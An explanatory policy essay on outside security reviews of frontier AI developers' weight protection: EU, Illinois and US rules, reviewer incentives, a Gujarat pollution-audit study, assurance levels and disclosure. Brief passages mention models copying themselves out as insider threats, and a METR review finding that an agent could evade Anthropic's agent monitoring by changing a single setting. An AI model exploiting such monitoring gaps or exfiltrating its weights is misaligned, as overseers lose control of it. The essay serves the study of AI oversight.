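The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to adequately protect those models, and the infrastructure that holds them, against theft. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* offers one way to show compliance. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs commits to the code's measures, and the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, can assess the company against them. Following the code doesn't conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal obligation and must show compliance another way.

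The code covers outside security reviews in an appendix. Their stated objective is "independent external validation of security mitigation effectiveness if internal expertise is inadequate". To meet it, signatories are to obtain "regular independent external security reviews as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models.

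The condition about expertise matters most, because a developer with a strong security team can decide that its expertise is adequate and forgo outside review, even though an outside reviewer might have disagreed. The code also lets signatories replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For this measure, the replacement would presumably still have to involve outsiders, because the objective calls for them.

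Signatories have less freedom over tests of the model. They must have independent outsiders evaluate it unless it is similar to a model that has already passed, or they searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. A signatory must justify having no outside evaluator to the AI Office, but the code doesn't require a similar justification for having no outside security review.

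Each signatory has to name the attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and attackers who don't work for a state. Insiders include managers, infiltrated spies and models that copy themselves out. The non-state attackers are comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with attack infrastructure already in place but no access to the company. This group is close to the class of attacker that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. Signatories must also consider any other attackers they expect, such as a foreign state they expect to go after their model weights.

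The signatory picks its reviewers, who must not depend on it financially or operationally and must be free to reach their own conclusions. A single fee probably wouldn't make a reviewer dependent, but a firm that earns most of its income from one developer would struggle to qualify. Before a model goes on the market, the signatory normally sends the AI Office a report, along with any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The signatory publishes a summary, without sensitive details, only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

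Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach their obligations under the Act. That month it also asked questions about security practices, and companies can answer these without letting anyone into their buildings.

#### Annual audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). That month, DLA Piper (2026) called it the only AI law in the United States that requires a third-party audit. The vote was 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

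The main duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) apply to "large frontier developers". These developers have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, they must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. Each year they must also hire a third party to audit their compliance.

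An auditor can therefore check whether a developer protects its weights as it said it would. But legislators didn't specify how strong the protection has to be, so two developers with very different targets can both pass. Because a developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework, its lawyers may advise it to promise less.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of working with experts in the *safety* of frontier models. The act doesn't specifically require experts in breaking into networks or guarding data centres, so a firm could qualify without knowing much about how model weights might be stolen.

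Auditors get access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can make them read these on its premises and restrict note-taking. The act doesn't mention penetration tests, so an auditor who wants evidence that the developer's systems can resist attack may have to rely on the developer's own tests or persuade it to allow new ones.

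The report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material departures, recommend improvements and assess internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger its security, but must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. State authorities can ask for the report, though the developer may redact their copy on the same grounds.

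This changes the disclosure argument because, once the audits begin, outsiders will know that every large developer has a result. A firm that withholds its result can then no longer pass as one that was never reviewed, though it may still be able to conceal a particular weakness by redacting it.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, or 0.2 and 0.6 percent of the revenue at which audits become mandatory. A large developer might worry more about the published report than the fine.

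The act also has a gap in its coverage of weight theft. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, but the part of the definition that covers unauthorised copying of weights applies only if the copying results in death or injury. By contrast, signatories to the European Commission's code must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, explicitly including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning of the model's involvement.

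#### California, New York and the bills about reviewers

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois act closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act in its definitions, thresholds and structure. Illinois adds a mandatory audit. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and how they use third parties to assess risks, so a developer can comply without inviting anyone to review its security. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

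These laws can still make voluntary review somewhat more attractive. A company that has to describe its security publicly may want an outsider to check the description first, particularly since Illinois will penalise materially false statements about how a large developer implements its framework, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. A favourable review would help to show good faith, while an unfavourable one would make it hard for the company to keep claiming that its security was sound.

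Two California bills from 2025 concerned the reviewers more than the developers. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. This addresses the fear of legal exposure, but it could protect a developer whose certifier had been lenient. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them. A public register could help a developer find a reviewer, though enrolment alone wouldn't show that the reviewer had the skill to stop spies. According to DLA Piper, Virginia has told its officials to study whether a system of independent verification organisations is feasible.

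#### Washington's voluntary measures and a stricter bill

The federal government has so far relied on cooperation. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Agencies must also design a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

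Although the order's policy statement mentions protecting American intellectual property from theft, its provisions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insiders concern models that developers have shared with the government. They would help prevent a leak from an agency, but they don't provide for inspections of a developer's own servers. By its own terms, the section on frontier models also can't be used to require a licence or approval for new models.

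In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor of internal controls could examine who can copy the model weights. But the accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, so it gives outsiders no legal means to make a company include weight access in the audit, use a particular auditor or publish the findings. The accord also covers xAI, which took no part in METR's first round of assessments.

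A bill in Congress would go much further. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed independent audits and transparency reports for large frontier developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) states that the very largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation that the government licenses and oversees.

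These assessors would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. This is more demanding than the Illinois audit, where a weak promise can be enough to pass. If theft of the weights could lead to a catastrophe, weight security should fall within the assessment. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day, or about $30 million over a month.

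The online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that only about five companies would be in the top group, which requires $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI development. The lower group of "large" developers, which requires $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in development spending over three years, would need an annual audit.

### Who stays outside

Meta refused to sign the EU code in July 2025, and the first list of signatories, published that August, included no Chinese developers. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the AI Act if they offer a sufficiently capable model in Europe. But they haven't promised to get outside security reviews, even under the code's lenient conditions, or to send the results to the AI Office.

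The American laws can exempt smaller developers from audits. In Illinois, a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 calculations but has revenue of $500 million or less must publish basic information about the model, but it needs no safety framework or audit. This could include a research company that has raised billions from investors and sells almost nothing. Such a company would also have few customers to ask about its security, so it would have little legal or commercial reason to invite a review. The federal bill would cover more of these companies because its revenue threshold is ten times lower, but it would still exempt a developer with hardly any sales from the audit.

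Other developers fall below the computing threshold, which stays fixed as training methods improve. If better algorithms kept halving the computation needed about every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 calculations today would take an eighth as many in two years. A developer could then train an equally capable model without coming under the act at all. Legislators have a good reason to spare small firms, since an annual audit costs such firms proportionally more, but a small firm's model is as attractive to a thief as an equally capable one from a large firm.

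Foreign developers are hard to reach even where a law applies to them. Illinois can demand an audit from a company that does business there, but its attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from one with no staff or assets in the United States. A developer that offers its models only in its own country may have no duty under American or European law. Other governments could invite it to accept reviewers, but they would have little to threaten it with if it refused.

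Legal audit requirements also mostly don't cover companies that only hold copies of a model's weights. The Illinois duties apply to whoever trains a frontier model, so a cloud provider that only hosts the weights doesn't need an audit under the act. The developer's auditor may ask about the provider's buildings, but access will depend on the contract between the developer and the provider.

These security duties end once a developer publishes a model's weights. Illinois requires a framework only for protecting unreleased weights, and signatories of the EU code can stop protecting a model against theft once anyone may download it. The code's security measures also don't apply to a closed model if a more capable model can be downloaded, so one powerful open release can exempt several closed models. This exemption makes sense to the extent that the danger comes from what a thief could do with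 the model, since the thief could download a better one.

An open-weight developer needs to protect its weights before release, as any developer does, but it has less commercial reason to pay for a review. If it plans to give the model away in three months, a theft deprives it of only a short head start. The public may lose more, because the thief gets the model before the developer has finished testing it and decided whether it is safe to release.

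## How much should an outsider trust a favourable review?

Customers and governments usually hear about a voluntary security review when the developer announces a good result. The more often a badly protected company would have received the same result, the less it shows about the developer's security.

### Where the developer can shape the result

The developer's influence starts with the choice of reviewer. Security firms differ in how hard they look, and a company that has worked with several of them knows which ones write lenient reports. The developer also pays for the review. With a fixed fee, reviewers are paid the same whatever they find, but they may still hope for another contract. Non-profit evaluators have a similar problem even if they take no money, because they need access to future models. Brundage and colleagues warn that these evaluators may therefore feel pressure to avoid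 findings that could lead the developer to withdraw that access.

A review's scope also affects how much an outsider should trust it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion that is right about the part examined but wrong about the company. For example, a chatbot could get a clean report while its developer leaves the weight storage exposed. Such exposure matters in practice because thieves have already stolen research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies.

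The standard a review applies matters as much as the systems it covers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its own safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its application are good enough for the risk. A company can honestly pass a compliance review even if its framework is weak. As of May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, had committed to compliance reviews.

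A developer can also choose a convenient date. Charnock and colleagues list four options for when an assessment happens: whenever the developer likes, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced. If the developer chooses the date, it can wait until a messy move to new servers is over. Even with a fixed date, staff can spend the week before it closing old accounts. Reviewers can partly counter this by asking for access lists and logs from before the developer knew they were coming.

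What reviewers find can depend on how much they are allowed to see. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could avoid it if a single setting was changed. METR said some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A reviewer who saw only the policy documents would probably have reported that Anthropic monitors its agents and missed these gaps.

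The developer can often still influence what outsiders see after the reviewers have finished. It may be able to redact the report, as OpenAI could with the summary of the METR and Redwood pilot, and it usually decides whether to publish anything at all. By withholding unfavourable reviews, a developer can mislead outsiders even when the reviewers are honest.

### Illustration: what a pass is worth

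Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is as likely to meet a certain standard as not. Suppose also that reviewers pass 95 percent of developers that meet the standard and 40 percent of those that don't. These figures are invented.

Suppose 100 of 200 firms are sound, and reviewers pass 95 of the sound firms and 40 of the unsound ones. Then 95 of the 135 firms that pass are sound, so a favourable review should raise an outsider's confidence that a firm is sound from 50 to about 70 percent. If stricter reviewers still pass 95 of the sound firms but only 10 of the unsound ones, 95 of the 105 firms that pass are sound, and confidence should rise to about 90 percent.

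Now suppose a firm can commission three independent reviews in private and publish only a pass. An unsound firm has a 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, chance of failing all three lenient reviews, so it has a 78 percent chance of getting at least one pass to publish. A sound firm almost always gets a pass. An outsider who knows firms can do this should raise their belief that the firm is sound only to about 56 percent.

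| What the firm does | Sound firms that can announce this | Unsound firms that can announce this | Belief that the firm is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lenient review, a pass | 95% | 40% | 70% |
| One strict review, a pass | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| Three lenient reviews, publishes only a pass | over 99% | 78% | 56% |
| Three strict reviews, publishes only a pass | over 99% | 27% | 79% |
| Three lenient reviews, publishes all, and all are passes | 86% | 6% | 93% |

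How much a pass should raise an outsider's trust depends mostly on how rarely unsound firms get one. If lenient reviewers passed every sound firm instead of 95 percent of them, an outsider's confidence in a firm that passed would rise only from 70 to 71 percent. Three lenient reviews can be almost uninformative or very informative, depending on whether the firm has to publish all of them.

The outsider's initial estimate matters too. Someone who thinks only one developer in five meets the standard should put the chance that a particular developer meets it at 37 percent after a lenient pass and 70 percent after a strict one. An outsider who assumes few companies can stop a hostile state should therefore remain doubtful after an ordinary favourable review against that standard.

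The assumption that the three reviews are independent is optimistic. If all three reviewers use the same methods, they will tend to miss the same weaknesses. In that case, an unsound firm gains less by shopping around for a favourable review, but three published passes also justify less than 93 percent confidence that a firm is sound.

Nobody has measured these rates for reviews of AI security. Economists have measured something close to them for pollution audits in India.

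### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, who measures their emissions on three visits. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. On paper, auditors could lose their certification for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

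Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 factories, most of them textile plants, and assigned about half at random to new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
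- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per factory in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned without notice to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

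Under the old rules, a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers also had engineers recheck some of the factories that were still under the old rules. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93 percent of these factories as within the legal limit, but 59 percent of the engineers' readings were above it. The false readings tended to be just under the limit. Auditors put 73 percent of factories between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19 percent of the engineers' readings fell in that range.

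Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Duflo and colleagues found that some audit firms working under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement can't simply be due to better auditors joining the scheme.

These results allow a rough estimate of the rate that matters most in the illustration, which is how often a case that should fail gets a pass. If auditors passed every reading that was truly within the limit, they also passed about 65 percent of those above it under the old rules and about 14 percent under the new. If a reading was equally likely to be within or above the limit before the audit, a pass would raise the probability that it was within the limit to about 61 percent under the old rules and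 88 percent under the new.

Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at factories under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread). Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The size of the average effect also depends partly on a few extremely high readings at factories under the old rules, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think these were genuine.

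The dirtiest factories changed most, probably because they were most at risk from an honest report. When the regulator's inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70 percent of the time. For pollution up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in less than 10 percent of cases.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they did not randomize it separately. The results also cover only two years, and they note that over a longer period the people doing the backchecks might start to collude with the auditors.

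### What carries over to AI security

In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. They believed that auditors in all these markets had poor incentives to tell the truth. AI developers also hire their security reviewers directly, so the reviewers have the same conflict of interest.

The Gujarat auditors' habit of reporting narrow compliance is also a warning about reviews of AI developers. A report with no findings would look suspicious. A report with five minor findings, all fixed by publication, would look much more convincing and be just as easy to write. A price too low to cover the work should also raise doubts.

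A second team could backcheck some parts of a security review. It could pull the list of privileged accounts again, or send the same harmless file through the same network exit, and compare its results with the first team's. Whoever pays for the review could also secretly plant a weakness and see whether the reviewers report it, as in a theoretical proposal for testing auditors that Duflo and colleagues mention. At an AI company, a trusted employee could leave a dummy checkpoint on a badly protected server. If reviewers find only three of ten planted faults, outsiders learn something about how far to trust a clean report from them, at least for faults of that kind.

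A backcheck by a second security team can't settle whether the company as a whole could stop a hostile intelligence service, because a team that finds no route to the weights may have missed the same route as the first. A chimney's emissions are easier to check, because engineers can measure them again ten days later.

Random assignment would be awkward as well. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms were available for hundreds of similar factories. There are few frontier developers and few qualified reviewers, and a randomly chosen reviewer might already work for a rival. Reviewers also need time to learn how a developer's systems fit together. For complex clients, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

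The biggest difference is that the law required Gujarat's factories to submit an audit, while an AI developer that dislikes its assigned reviewer can call off a voluntary review without breaking any rule. Even with that requirement, each year between a quarter and a third of the factories in the experiment didn't submit one. The experiment shows that better incentives can make auditors more honest and that honest reports can change behaviour when someone punishes bad results, but it doesn't show what honest reports achieve without that punishment.

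### Four levels of assurance

A reader of a favourable report needs to know how deeply the reviewers looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. An AAL describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusions, so a high level is possible even when they conclude that a company's security is terrible. AALs are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels, which describe how strong an attacker the protection should stop.

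| Level | Typical duration | What auditors can see | What may still escape them | Estimated readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through its interface, some internal documents, key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Parts of the system's inner workings, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
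| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, laboratory tests of hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon, and Brundage and colleagues called those dates uncertain. They thought every frontier developer should have at least an AAL-1 audit and that the leading companies should soon move up to AAL-2.

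The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 probably matters most for the security of weights. An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says and might read that two people must approve every copy of the weights. An AAL-2 auditor would sample copies from the logs and look for the approvals. Either could miss a server the company had deliberately hidden. AAL-3 should catch most such concealment, and AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty.

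Brundage and colleagues rated the best practice in late 2025 as AAL-1. One of their examples is METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. Most outside evaluators at the time had no more access than ordinary customers, and each assessment covered a single point in time. Conventional security audits were much better established, but outsiders had paid far less attention to protecting model weights and to other problems specific to AI.

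OpenAI's November 2026 agreements resemble AAL-2 in length but don't cover theft. A developer could have a private security review at AAL-2 or above, but outsiders can't give it credit for a review they know nothing about.

Deeper audits cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold above which Illinois will require audits, $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue. The fee alone is therefore a poor reason for a large developer to choose a shallower audit, though a small developer could struggle to pay it.

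The levels are of limited use to an outsider, as the probability illustration shows, because nobody has tested how often an unsound firm passes at each one. Fewer unsound firms should pass at AAL-2 than at AAL-1, but nobody knows whether the rates are, say, 40 percent at AAL-1 and 10 percent at AAL-2, or 40 and 35.

### Independence and who pays

Financial auditing offers some discouraging precedents. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They propose several safeguards for AI:

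- The lead auditor holds no shares in the company, and everyone else involved discloses theirs.
- No single client provides a material part of an audit firm's income.
- The firm keeps audits strictly separate from consulting.
- Cooling-off periods apply to moves between auditors and developers, in either direction.
- Standard contract terms make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor.

Some rules on reviewers' independence are hard to apply in such a small industry. Other professions often treat 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees as the point where one client becomes too important. A specialist with four frontier developers as equal clients would get 25 percent from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or auditors with other kinds of work. Many experts also own shares in their former employers, which they can't easily sell if the company is private. These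 experts could do narrow technical work under someone else's lead.

The paper has several co-authors who work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. More demand for audits would benefit these organisations, although some of the proposed rules would restrict them.

Even under strict rules, the developer still pays its own reviewer. Brundage and colleagues want other sources of funding soon, and list insurers, funds run by regulators, levies on the industry and payments from business customers in sensitive sectors. At AAL-3, they would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. They don't recommend a particular funding model because there is little evidence beyond a few studies, such as the one in Gujarat.

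Insurers have good reason to want an accurate report because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but for stolen weights their interest covers only the losses they insure. A fund paid for by an industry levy would avoid this problem. It could keep a list of qualified reviewers and offer a developer three names, letting the developer strike one. The developer could then exclude a firm it has good reason to distrust, but couldn't pick its favourite. The developer would still have to agree to the arrangement.

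Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee AI auditors, similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The AI body could have a second team repeat part of an audit, and it could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation. Without such a body, a reviewer who passes companies with poor security may face no consequences until somebody steals a model.

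### Candour or accountability

There is a reasonable case for keeping reviews confidential and leaving the response to the developer. Engineers know about shortcuts, such as a command that skips an approval, and they are more likely to mention them if their words won't appear in a newspaper or a court case. Nuclear operators defend their secret peer reviews on the same grounds. Brundage and colleagues note that media backlash over safety problems can encourage developers to hide information and assessors to soften their conclusions.

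Repairs may also go faster without a formal verdict. In penetration testing, the testers and the company often work together, fixing one weakness and then looking for the next. If a verdict depends on each finding, the company has a reason to dispute it before fixing it. Secrecy also keeps thieves from learning which weaknesses remain unrepaired.

One objection to invited reviews is that a bad result doesn't require anyone to act, so the next reviewers may find the same open server a year later. A good result can also do harm if executives treat a pass on a narrow review as permission to postpone expensive protection. Outsiders can likewise read too much into a narrow pass. Financial auditors call a similar problem the "expectations gap", in which the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less.

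A report can help hold a company accountable without being published, though people on both sides of this argument sometimes treat publication and accountability as the same thing. In Gujarat, the auditors sent their reports to the factory and the regulator, and the worst polluters cut their pollution because of what the regulator might do. An AI developer could likewise keep a report from the public but give it to someone with power over the company. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators.

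Showing the report to the company's board makes engineers somewhat less candid, since they may be nearly as wary of their own board as of the press. Reviewers can reduce this effect by leaving out who told them what. A board that wants the next model released quickly may also do very little with the report, so outsiders would have more reason to trust a review if an insurer, a large customer or a public authority also read it. The case for complete confidentiality is strongest for a first review, when the company doesn't yet know how bad its problems are. It weakens each year that the same serious problems remain unfixed.

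### What a public summary should contain

The public still needs some information, even if only a few people read the full report. Charnock and colleagues set out four degrees of disclosure: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They favour detailed reports for model behaviour, but for weight security a standard summary that keeps the technical details secret is probably the better compromise.

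Brundage and colleagues propose that the public summary give the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions, and include the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair. The table adds some items that a reader would need in order to notice the kinds of influence a developer can have on a review.

| Item | What a reader can learn from it | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and sites in scope, with exclusions and reasons | Whether the reviewers looked at every copy of the weights | Vague wording, such as "core infrastructure" |
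| Standard, version and attackers considered | Whether a pass covers insiders or foreign states | A company can pass against a standard that is too low |
| Dates of the review and the period it covers | Whether the result is out of date | A new cluster may have opened the following week |
| Reviewer, payer and other business between them | How independent the reviewer was | Hopes of future work don't appear in the accounts |
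| Other reviews started in the same period | Whether the company shopped for a pass | The company may call a failed review "consulting" |
| Access that the developer refused | Where the reviewers had to rely on its word | Reviewers may not ask for what they expect to be refused |
| Open findings by severity, and the age of the oldest | Whether the company repairs what reviewers find | The company may haggle over severity or merge several findings into one |

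The number of open findings is the easiest figure to misread. Suppose developer A reports 14 open findings, none of them severe and the oldest 50 days old, after a review that covered every known copy of its weights and considered insiders. Developer B reports no open findings after a review that only tested its public interface against outside hackers. An outsider has more reason to trust A, because its review covered more. If customers compared only the totals, developers would learn to hire reviewers who find less. The age of serious findings is harder to misread, because a thorough review doesn't make a developer slow to fix problems.

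A summary that names a building excluded from the review could help a thief, so the developer should describe the building only in general terms. News that two severe weaknesses are still open might encourage an attacker to keep looking. The parties could agree to publish such figures after a fixed delay, say 90 days, whether or not the developer has finished the repairs. This would give the developer time to make the repairs and a reason to finish them before the deadline.

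Shopping for a pass is easier to prevent than most other problems. The developer and the reviewer can announce the review, its scope and its standard when they sign the contract, much as scientists register a study before they know the results. If a company announces three reviews and publishes one, anyone can ask about the other two. In the illustration, publishing all three lenient results raises the reader's belief from 56 percent to 93 percent. A company could still hold an unannounced trial run, fix what it finds and then invite the official reviewers, but that would be harmless as long as it really made the fixes.

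The summary remains the company's account unless somebody who has read the full report vouches for it. METR has done this for an Anthropic document on model risks. According to Brundage and colleagues, METR read an unredacted version and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. A second security firm could do the same for a review of weight security, and could also recheck a few of the repairs. A customer could also require in its contract that serious findings be fixed by an agreed date. A developer that missed the date would then lose money, and the customer would not need to see where the weaknesses were.
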